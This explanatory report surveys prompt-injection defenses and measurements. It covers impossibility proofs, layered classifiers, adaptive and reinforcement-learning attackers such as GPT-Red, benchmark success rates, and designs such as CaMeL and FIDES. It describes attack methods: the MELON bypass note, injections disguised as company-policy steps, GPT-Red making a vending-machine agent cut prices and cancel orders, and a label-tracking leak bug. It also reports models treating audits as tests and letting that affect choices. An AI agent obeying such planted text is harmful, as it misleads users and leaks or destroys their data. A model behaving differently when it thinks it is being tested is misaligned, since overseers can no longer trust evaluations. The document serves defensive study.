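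*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The reference agent's behavior is the standard for the real one, so nobody has to write a separate policy for what each task may release. A computer can check proofs that the real agent meets this standard, and the proofs hold even if the real model behaves in the worst possible way.

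This is the closest existing counterpart to the definition of memory safety. It applies to agents that make a plan and then carry it out. If the developer's agent had to write its plan before opening the setup file, the plan could not include the file's steps. A reference agent that never obeys untrusted content wouldn't install the libraries either, unless someone had declared the file trusted.

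Declaring a source trusted creates problems. Chang and colleagues note that an attacker may work inside the organization or compromise a trusted source. An agent may also save a stranger's rule in its long-term memory and later treat it as trusted guidance. Source labels are still useful for restricting what an agent can do, especially when software outside the model enforces the restrictions, but they can't establish that a trusted source is honest.

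### What the impossibility results assume

Pant and colleagues give a proof that perfect prevention is impossible inside a standard model. They start with the problem of working out from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½(1 − *TV*),

where *TV* is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With a distance of 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. At the input layer the two must overlap, because a standard model gives the same word the same embedding whoever wrote it. For later layers, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains.

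They then argue that an attacker can phrase the same content in unlimited ways, while training covers only a finite number of them. Good behavior on the training examples therefore can't guarantee that a new phrasing will never change whether the model calls a tool or refuses a request.

That part of the proof is convincing, but its conclusion that the model must fail on some phrasing doesn't follow. A model could behave correctly on phrasings it has never seen, even though nobody could certify this from its training. In the paper's experiment, two small models refused the harmful requests under all five attacks, although the attacks changed the wording of their replies. The theorem also doesn't cover models with tamper-proof source labels, such as ASIDE, or systems in which separate software authorizes each action. ASIDE's attack success rates show that a model the theorem doesn't cover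 can still be vulnerable.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a different limit, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean. It applies to wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Let *f*(*x*) be a score for how unsafe the model's response to prompt *x* is, and call the prompt safe if *f*(*x*) is below a threshold *τ*. Suppose the wrapper *D* leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is continuous, meaning that it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. Now take a sequence of safe prompts *x*₁, *x*₂, … that approach a prompt *z* with *f*(*z*) = *τ*. Since *D*(*xₙ*) = *xₙ* for every *n*, continuity requires that *D*(*z*) = *z*. The wrapper therefore leaves *z* unchanged even though *z* is not safe, so it can't make every prompt safe.

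The proof is sound, but it covers few real defenses. Prompts are strings of separate tokens, so two different prompts can't be arbitrarily close. A borderline prompt may also do little harm, and the theorem guarantees clearly unsafe prompts only if the score rises steeply enough past the threshold. The theorem doesn't cover better training, changes to the model's architecture, or filters that reject suspicious prompts.

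Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument is informal but harder to rebut. If a genuine approval and a forged one reach the agent as identical text, and the agent can't check which it has received, it has to treat them alike. If it acts on such a message with probability *p*, forgeries succeed with probability *p*, and the agent wrongly ignores a share 1 − *p* of the genuine approvals. The two error rates add up to 1 however good the model is. The agent can only do better by getting more evidence, such as by asking the department head.

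People face the same limit. CERT.at recalls a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this", meaning that the secretary should check whether it was genuine. The secretary followed the instructions in the email instead. Clearer instructions from the chief executive would have prevented that mistake, but even a careful secretary might have believed a good enough forgery. With the setup file, running the agent on a machine that holds no access keys worth stealing is simpler for the developer than judging the third step correctly.

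## How well do stacked mitigations now hold against prompt injection?

Stacked mitigations now stop nearly all the known attacks that AI companies test them on, but they do much worse against an attacker built to beat them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a test in which two automated attackers tried to hijack another of the company's models, Claude Opus 5, in the same 40 coding scenarios. The older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts and the newer one in 90.93%. A filter on incoming text cut the newer attacker's success rate to 18.21%, but with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40.

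### The layers around a model

The email agent from the earlier example has several defenses against the stranger's hidden request to forward the bank's messages. Before release, the developer trains the model on many such attacks so that it learns to ignore them. When the agent opens the mail, a separate classifier reads each message and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. If the classifier misses the request and the model obeys, the model writes a call to the forwarding tool. A second classifier then examines the call and can block it before the software sends anything. Between releases, the developer runs automated attackers against the model and trains the next version on the attacks that worked.

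Anthropic's products have all of these layers. The company calls the classifiers on incoming text "probes" and runs them in many of its products. A setting called auto mode adds the check on proposed actions, and by September 2026 it was the default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

In the best case, the layers' failure rates multiply. If the model obeys 5% of attacks, the probes miss 20% and the action check misses 10%, then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks get through. This holds only if an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next, but attackers look for texts that get past all of them.

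### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

The usual baseline for such defenses comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team built adaptive attacks, which are refined against a particular defense, for twelve published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the twelve mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers out of a model, and the others address prompt injection.

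Each automated attack runs in a loop in which a program proposes some text, scores the defended system's response, and uses the score to write the next attempt. One version used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. Another kept a pool of the best attacks so far and had a language model vary them. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defenses by hand.

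| Defense | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt by source | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to obey only one part of the prompt | All cases tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Over 90% each |
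| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two defenses at the top of the table and 2% against Meta-SecAlign.

Attackers adapted to MELON by exploiting how it compares two runs of the model. The first run uses the user's request, and the second replaces it with a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the tools' output probably caused it. The attackers' program soon found that it could add a note telling any system that was only summarizing to skip the injected instructions. The malicious call then appeared only in the first run, so MELON didn't detect it.

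These results show that attackers can break the defenses, but not how much work it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not tightly limit computing power, and they gave the search program each classifier's confidence score, which an attacker sending an email would not see. They mostly tested one defense at a time, although they report that combining several classifiers did not stop the attacks either. They still recommend classifiers as one layer among several, because classifiers block unsophisticated attackers and are easy to install.

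### GPT-Red

Nasr and colleagues drew a lesson from earlier work on image recognition, where training a model on a fixed set of attacks never made it robust for long. Training helped only when it kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a large-scale attempt to do this for language models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an earlier automated attacker, also trained by reinforcement learning, for the company's browser agent.

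GPT-Red learned by attacking a group of defending models. In each round it controlled part of a scenario, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. It earned a reward if it made the defender fail in a specified way, and the defender earned a reward for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and kept the attacker inside the company.

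OpenAI tested the automated attacker GPT-Red against the older model GPT-5.1 in a rebuilt version of an existing red-teaming contest, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. In the contest Nasr and colleagues ran nine months earlier, people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search program broke 69%. The two contests differ too much for a direct comparison, but automated attackers have clearly improved.

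GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It refined its attacks on a simulated copy of the agent, then used them on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

The training seems to have worked well against GPT-Red's own attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, failed on 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but now succeeds less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also checked that the model had not become safer just by refusing more work.

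But GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and the test, so the model already knew the attacker's habits, even though the test environments were new. An outside test found much less improvement. Gray Swan, which runs public contests in attacking AI models, has a benchmark of indirect prompt injections written by contestants. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.5, which was not trained on the finished GPT-Red's attacks. These figures appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Gray Swan developed the test with two government institutes and several AI companies. The two tests measure different kinds of injection, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that a model can learn to resist one very good attacker without becoming much harder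 for others to fool.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

Gray Swan built its benchmark from contest attacks that worked on several models. The attacks are designed to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or moving money. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds in one attempt and within 15 attempts.

| Model | Version of the test | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
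|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | – | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust non-Anthropic model in September, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without probes or auto mode, while the other companies' models ran with whatever protections their public versions include, so the Claude models' lead is probably real. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November, so Fable 5.1 is no longer the company's newest model.

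Opus 5 appears twice because the same model's rate more than doubled in less than six weeks. Gray Swan had expanded the test from 28 scenarios to 37 and added hundreds of newer attacks. The September test also included a feature of the real product that passes some requests to an older model. Either change could have raised the rate. A buyer who compared Opus 5's 2.0% in July with Fable 5.1's 1.0% in September would underestimate how much better Fable 5.1 did.

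Anthropic's browser test compares models with and without the full set of mitigations. Professional attackers wrote the injections for 129 web environments, and each model faced ten attempts per environment.

| Model (with thinking) | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Environments broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
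| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

"Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced successful attacks from about 406 to one. In a September version with 110 environments, attackers succeeded in 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards and in none with auto mode. These are very good results for the layers, but the September attackers had developed their injections against an older model, Opus 4.7, and had not refined them against auto mode. Nasr and colleagues did refine their attacks against the defenses they broke.

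### One attempt or two hundred

A rate per attempt says little about what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

We can check this formula against Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a 79% chance of success after eight attempts and near certainty well before 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

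The formula fails because scenarios differ greatly in difficulty. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number used in Anthropic's later tests of the same kind. Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time in two of the 14 scenarios, 10% of the time in nine, and never in the other three. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 17.9%. After 200 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the first 11 and failed in the other three, a success rate of 78.6%.

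In general, if scenario *i* has its own success probability *pᵢ* and there are *n* scenarios, the share broken after *k* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1/*n*) · Σ(1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*.

Averaged across scenarios, the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is never higher than the simple formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives for the average *p*. It is much lower when a few easy scenarios account for most of the successes. The pattern also holds for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the formula predicts 38% within 15 attempts from a rate of 3.1% per attempt, but Gray Swan measured 20.0%.

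A company can't work out its own risk from an average, because it usually doesn't know which scenarios its agent resembles. An attacker may need only two or three attempts in one of the easy scenarios, while 200 may not be enough in one of the hard ones.

Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get 200 attempts, because they don't know the details of the system and repeated failures may give them away. GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine suggests that an attacker who can build a good enough copy of the target can avoid this limit by testing attacks on the copy and sending only the version that works. The attacker can then send the same text to many people. In Anthropic's example, one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarizes it. If these agents all run the same model with the same safeguards, a text that works on one may work on most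 of them.

### What zero successes can show

Auto mode's score of zero needs similar care. If the true success rate is *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Opus 5 faced 1,290 attempts in the browser test with auto mode on. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below 0.23%. But if all ten attempts in an environment tended to succeed or fail together, the test amounts to only 129 observations, and the upper limit is 2.3%.

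The results without safeguards support the more cautious figure. Opus 5 failed about 48 times, in only 11 of the 129 environments. If those failures had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 40 environments. Failures also clustered when Opus 5 operated a computer in September. The attacker's five successes in 2,800 attempts all came in one scenario.

Even 2.3% is a limit only for attacks resembling those in the test. No calculation of this kind covers an attacker who changes method.

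### Do the layers fail together?

The stronger coding attacker from September gives some evidence on whether the layers' effects multiply. Gray Swan trained it for longer than its predecessor and on more varied attacks. Both attackers trained on the 40 scenarios used in the test. Every model in the table had thinking on, and the last column is the rate with probes divided by the rate without them.

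| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes on | Share of successes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

Probes removed four-fifths of the successful attacks against Opus 5 but only a fifth of those against Sonnet 5. If probes and models failed independently, the last column would be about the same for every model. Attacks succeed much less often against Sonnet 5, and those that do succeed seem to be mostly ones that the probes also miss. This is what one would expect if both layers catch the obvious attacks and miss the subtle ones, though the runs with and without probes were separate, so some of the difference may have other causes. A company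 that adds probes to an already robust model may get much less from them than the results for Opus 5 suggest.

One safeguard can also undermine another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for hacking-related requests, to prevent misuse by the user. When it triggers, the product passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Coding scenarios with planted attacks triggered it often, and about 64% of the requests in the stronger attacker's test went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on a request Opus 4.8 handled, which implies that attacks succeeded on about 89% of those requests. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

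That last result is the best evidence that a model can resist an attacker much stronger than the usual tests provide. But Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the classifier had not flagged as hacking, which may have been easier to resist, and these came from at most 40 scenarios. Anthropic explains that Gray Swan trained the older version of the attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the latest. If the stronger version was trained and run the same way, it had no chance to adapt to Fable 5.1.

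### Attacks that don't look like instructions

Classifiers on incoming text work best when an attack looks like one, but many of the attacks that beat the classifiers in *The Attacker Moves Second* didn't look like attacks. In one case, the user had asked the agent to reschedule a meeting. The attack was a note describing a new company policy that required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a certain temporary file. The note presented the deletion as part of doing the job properly and didn't tell the agent to ignore its user. Nasr and colleagues found that such attacks were often disguised as a step the agent had to complete first.

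When training and classifiers make agents suspicious of commands from outside sources, attackers can instead supply a false fact or rule that the agent acts on while trying to be helpful. An email that falsely mentions a department head's approval need not even contain a command for a filter to find. Attackers made a similar move to code reuse after non-executable memory stopped injected instructions from running.

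The comparison also suggests that the check on proposed actions matters most, because it doesn't need to recognize the attack. It can test whether the user's request calls for deleting a file, however the idea got into the agent's context. But the check is itself a model's judgment, and it requires information about what the user has authorized. If company policy really did require the deletion, blocking it would be a mistake. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues noted that a text classifier strict enough to catch such notes would flag many more harmless messages.

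Code-reuse attacks took considerable technical effort, at least at first, and misleading an agent with a plausible note about company policy takes much less. But an attacker who takes over a program's control flow can often make it compute anything, while a misled agent can use only the tools it has and may refuse a strange request.

### Falling rates and worn-out tests

Some of the fall in published attack success rates comes from tests that no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic retired one well-known benchmark in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI reports the same problem with several of its own indirect injection tests, on which its latest model scores above 97%. In a February coding test, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, even without safeguards. In July, a different attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts in coding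 scenarios against its successor, Opus 4.8. The attacker was probably better, since the newer model is unlikely to have been worse.

Opus 5's jump from 2.68% to 90.93% is stronger evidence, because the model and scenarios stayed the same and only the attacker changed. Neither figure is a forecast for real products. The first measured how well Opus 5 resisted one particular attacker, and the second came from an attacker trained on the exact scenarios it would face, which few criminals can do.

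Defenses have also improved. On the browser test, Opus 5 resisted most of the attacks that worked on Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, which excludes models that contestants had targeted directly. The stronger coding attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only about a fifth of its attempts. An attacker using last year's tricks would now almost always fail against the best products, and most real attackers probably start with those tricks.

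Progress is uneven, however. Sonnet 5 resists injections in code better than the more capable Opus 5, so more capable models are not always more robust. Training against injections can also backfire, as when SecAlign made a large Llama model more likely to send unauthorized replies.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of how Anthropic's models behave. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These audits did not measure prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changes behavior. But if a model is more suspicious of odd emails when it thinks someone is testing it, the published attack success rates are too low.

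On this evidence, falling success rates mean that prompt injection is getting harder to exploit, as memory corruption did once stack canaries and address randomization spread. They don't yet mean that the vulnerability is being eliminated, because stronger attackers have so far succeeded much more often. The price of finding a working attack would be a better measure than the success rate, as it is for iPhone exploits. That price depends partly on how good automated attackers become. OpenAI can keep GPT-Red to itself, but the methods it describes are public, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defenses they tested with much simpler tools.

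## Can an agent's design make injection harmless, and what does that cost?

An agent's design can stop planted text from determining what the agent does, even if the text completely fools the model, but the text can still supply false information to a step the user asked for. The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. In published tests, the reduction ranged from a twelfth to nearly half of what an undefended agent can do.

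### Two rules of two

The simplest such design limits what any one agent may combine. The idea comes from browser security, where Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers to combine no more than two of three properties: untrustworthy input, a memory-unsafe language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019. A developer who wants Chrome to decode images from websites can write the decoder in a safe language, run a C++ decoder in a sandbox, or accept images only from a source that Chrome can verify cryptographically. Chromium's security team generally rejects new code that has all three properties, although some older code still breaks the rule.

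Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts this to AI agents. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise, for example by approving each message. The email agent that forwards a bank's messages to a stranger has all three. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or have the user approve every draft to an unfamiliar address.

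Meta also drew on *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which describes the trifecta as private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. Cutting off communication is hard because even a tool that only loads images can send out stolen text in an image's web address. The trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's third property also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments.

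The two rules of two match only in part:

| Chromium's rule | Meta's rule |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Untrustworthy input |
| High privilege | Access to private data or sensitive systems; ability to change things or communicate |
| Memory-unsafe language | No counterpart |

Meta's rule splits privilege into the power to read and the power to act. It has no counterpart to Chromium's condition about unsafe languages, because every agent contains a model that planted text might fool. A Chromium developer can write a component in Rust and let it handle hostile input with high privilege, but agent developers don't yet have an equivalent option.

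Meta's rule is also more permissive because it splits privilege, so an agent may combine hostile input with one kind of privilege. Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but later added to the piece that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things can do harm even without private data. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences, and accepts that an agent following it may still give its user false information.

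Cleaning the input doesn't carry over well to prompt injection either. Chromium lets a sandboxed process turn a complex image file into a plain grid of pixels, which a privileged process can then handle safely. But Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells developers to assume that anyone who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. For example, a model's summary of a malicious email may repeat the email's instruction. The guidelines make an exception for output in a very simple format, such as a list of numbers, and several agent designs rely on the same idea.

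### Deciding on the actions first

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard reliably. Each of their six design patterns protects an agent better but leaves it unable to do some tasks.

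| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what a planned email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
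| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads the outside text | Change values that the plan uses |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a whole program in advance | Change values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step, such as a database query |

The map-reduce pattern can leave an attacker with little to gain. Suppose a user asks an agent to email this month's invoices to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to accounts, but could have done the same by writing a real invoice.

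Restricting what the reading model may return has drawbacks. Red Hat describes a similar design in which agents without privileges may pass on only a few approved types of data, never free text. This design greatly reduces successful injections, but developers have to build it separately for each application, and the privileged agent sometimes fails because the restricted format leaves out information it needs.

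### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops the code-then-execute pattern furthest. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) goes through CaMeL's main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

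First, a planning model reads this request and nothing else. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program. On the second and third lines, it passes the notes to a second model. This reading model has no tools and can only return a value of the kind requested, such as an email address. The planning model never receives the notes or the returned values.

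The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it carries their tags. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that the user or developer supplied. The policy might allow the email only if the address is on a trusted list. Otherwise the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes that gives the attacker's address as Bob's new one, and the reading model returns that address. Willison's original dual-LLM design from 2023 would send the document to the attacker, even though the planning model never read the notes. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw and used the tags to fix it. The address is tagged as coming from an untrusted file, so the interpreter applies the policy and stops the email.

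If the attacker's line instead tells the assistant to delete the user's files, the assistant can't do it, because the program has no step that deletes files. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the second model can only change the value of a variable.

So the design guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program, and that every call the program makes must satisfy the policy, given the tags on its inputs. Both guarantees hold whatever the reading model outputs, but they depend on a correct interpreter, correct tags and a policy that forbids the right things.

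An attacker can still do some damage within those limits. A planted line could make the reading model name the wrong document. If Bob is allowed to read that document too, the policy allows it to be sent, and Bob gets last year's budget instead of this year's. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, planted text can falsify the summary.

CaMeL also works poorly when the agent's next step depends on what it reads, for example if a developer asks it to follow a setup file. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who see too many requests for approval may start to approve everything.

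### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps more of an ordinary agent's flexibility. Its planning model chooses one step at a time and sees the trusted part of each result. FIDES puts the untrusted part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then anything made from *x* and *y* has the readers

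*R*(*x*, *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

Anything made partly from untrusted data is itself untrusted. One policy allows a consequential tool call only if the agent based it on trusted data. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read all the data used to write it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read the notes, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the document, only Bob and Carol may receive an email that quotes both.

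FIDES can handle some tasks that depend on what the agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A second model without tools reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the planning model is allowed to see that answer. An attacker can change a no to a yes and cause an unwanted calendar event, but can't use a yes-or-no answer to pass instructions to the planning model.

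The protection weakens with each additional question. With *n* yes-or-no answers, an attacker can choose among as many as 2^*n* outcomes, so ten answers could select any of 1,024. A careful policy therefore has to limit the number of answers as well as their type. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few of the tasks needed it.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data doesn't flow directly to a place where outsiders can read it. Outsiders may still learn something about that data from the agent's actions. If an agent orders a certain medicine only when a patient's record contains a certain diagnosis, the pharmacy can infer the diagnosis from the order. Preventing such inferences would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

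### How many tasks the agent can no longer do

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

FIDES lost more. The table gives Costa and colleagues' results with the model GPT-4o and no attacks. The second column shows the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

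| Environment | Tasks that depend on what is read | Completed, no defense | Completed, simple agent with policies | Completed, FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. It reduced successful injections from 152 to none, not counting cases that Costa and colleagues removed because the benchmark had misjudged them.

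Some of the loss should shrink as models improve. GPT-4o often confused variable names, and when Costa and colleagues switched to o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score in the travel environment rose from 41% to 68%. Other failures are intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent.

Tests by other groups have found worse results. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. It completed 67% and 71% of the tasks without policy checks, but 37.5% on both models with them. With only 16 banking tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 64%, but the paper also cites another group's test in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested FIDES's policy on all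 97 tasks and measured 33.2% completion, against 62.5% for the paper's own policy, which tracks where data came from.

These results may be consistent with CaMeL's 77%, because Banking and Slack have by far the most tasks that depend on what the agent reads. In a real product, the interpreter could also ask the user to approve a blocked payment, so some of the lost tasks would need approval instead of failing. But a company that turned on strict policies for this kind of work should expect to lose much more than seven percentage points.

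The security the policies added is harder to measure. In Garby and colleagues' rerun, none of the 588 completed attacks on CaMeL succeeded with policies on, and 5 of 622 succeeded with policies off. Deciding on the program in advance stopped nearly all attacks even without the policies, so adding them seems to have meant losing almost half the tasks to block the last 1% of attacks.

AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to tell defenses apart. *APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out of its tests because the latest models resist its standard injections without any defense. These designs would be a bad bargain if real attackers used only AgentDojo's attacks, but an attacker who knows about CaMeL would ignore the program and target the values, where only the policies help. The case for these designs therefore rests more on their guarantees than on their measured success rates.

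Those guarantees are only as good as the policies behind them. In *APPA*'s own tests, two versions of FIDES let through between 5.0% and 30.8% of attacks on one benchmark under the harsher conditions. On another benchmark, FIDES enforced its policies, but they were too loose and didn't specify details such as the exact recipient of a message.

### Errors in the tracking

The tracking software can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found several in CaMeL's interpreter, including one that computer scientists have known about in other systems since the 1970s. Here is a version of it:

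```
rich = True
unsure = True
if balance > 10000: unsure = False
if unsure: rich = False
if rich: send_email("outsider@example.com", "rich!")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, the program skips the change to `rich` on the fourth line. CaMeL tags a variable as secret only when a line that depends on a secret changes that variable. So `rich` keeps its public tag even though its value reveals something about the balance, and the program sends the email.

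An attacker who can only edit the meeting notes can't write this program, because the planning model writes it without seeing the notes. Another of the bugs, which made an untrusted value trusted when it was inserted into a text template, looks more useful to such an attacker. If the program for Bob's document had built the recipient's address from a template, the attacker's address might have passed the policy.

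Garby and colleagues also criticized how CaMeL recovers from errors. When a program fails, the planning model tries again, but the retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks tags. Whether the policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

These are ordinary programming errors that programmers can fix, like the bugs in Rust's compiler. Garby and colleagues built their own agent system in the proof assistant Lean, with computer-checked proofs that it tracks labels correctly.

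Garby and colleagues' agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. It avoided CaMeL's heavy losses in task completion partly by letting the planning model "endorse" particular untrusted data, that is, declare it trusted before anyone has read it. Without this option, task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% on one model and from 65% to 54% on another.

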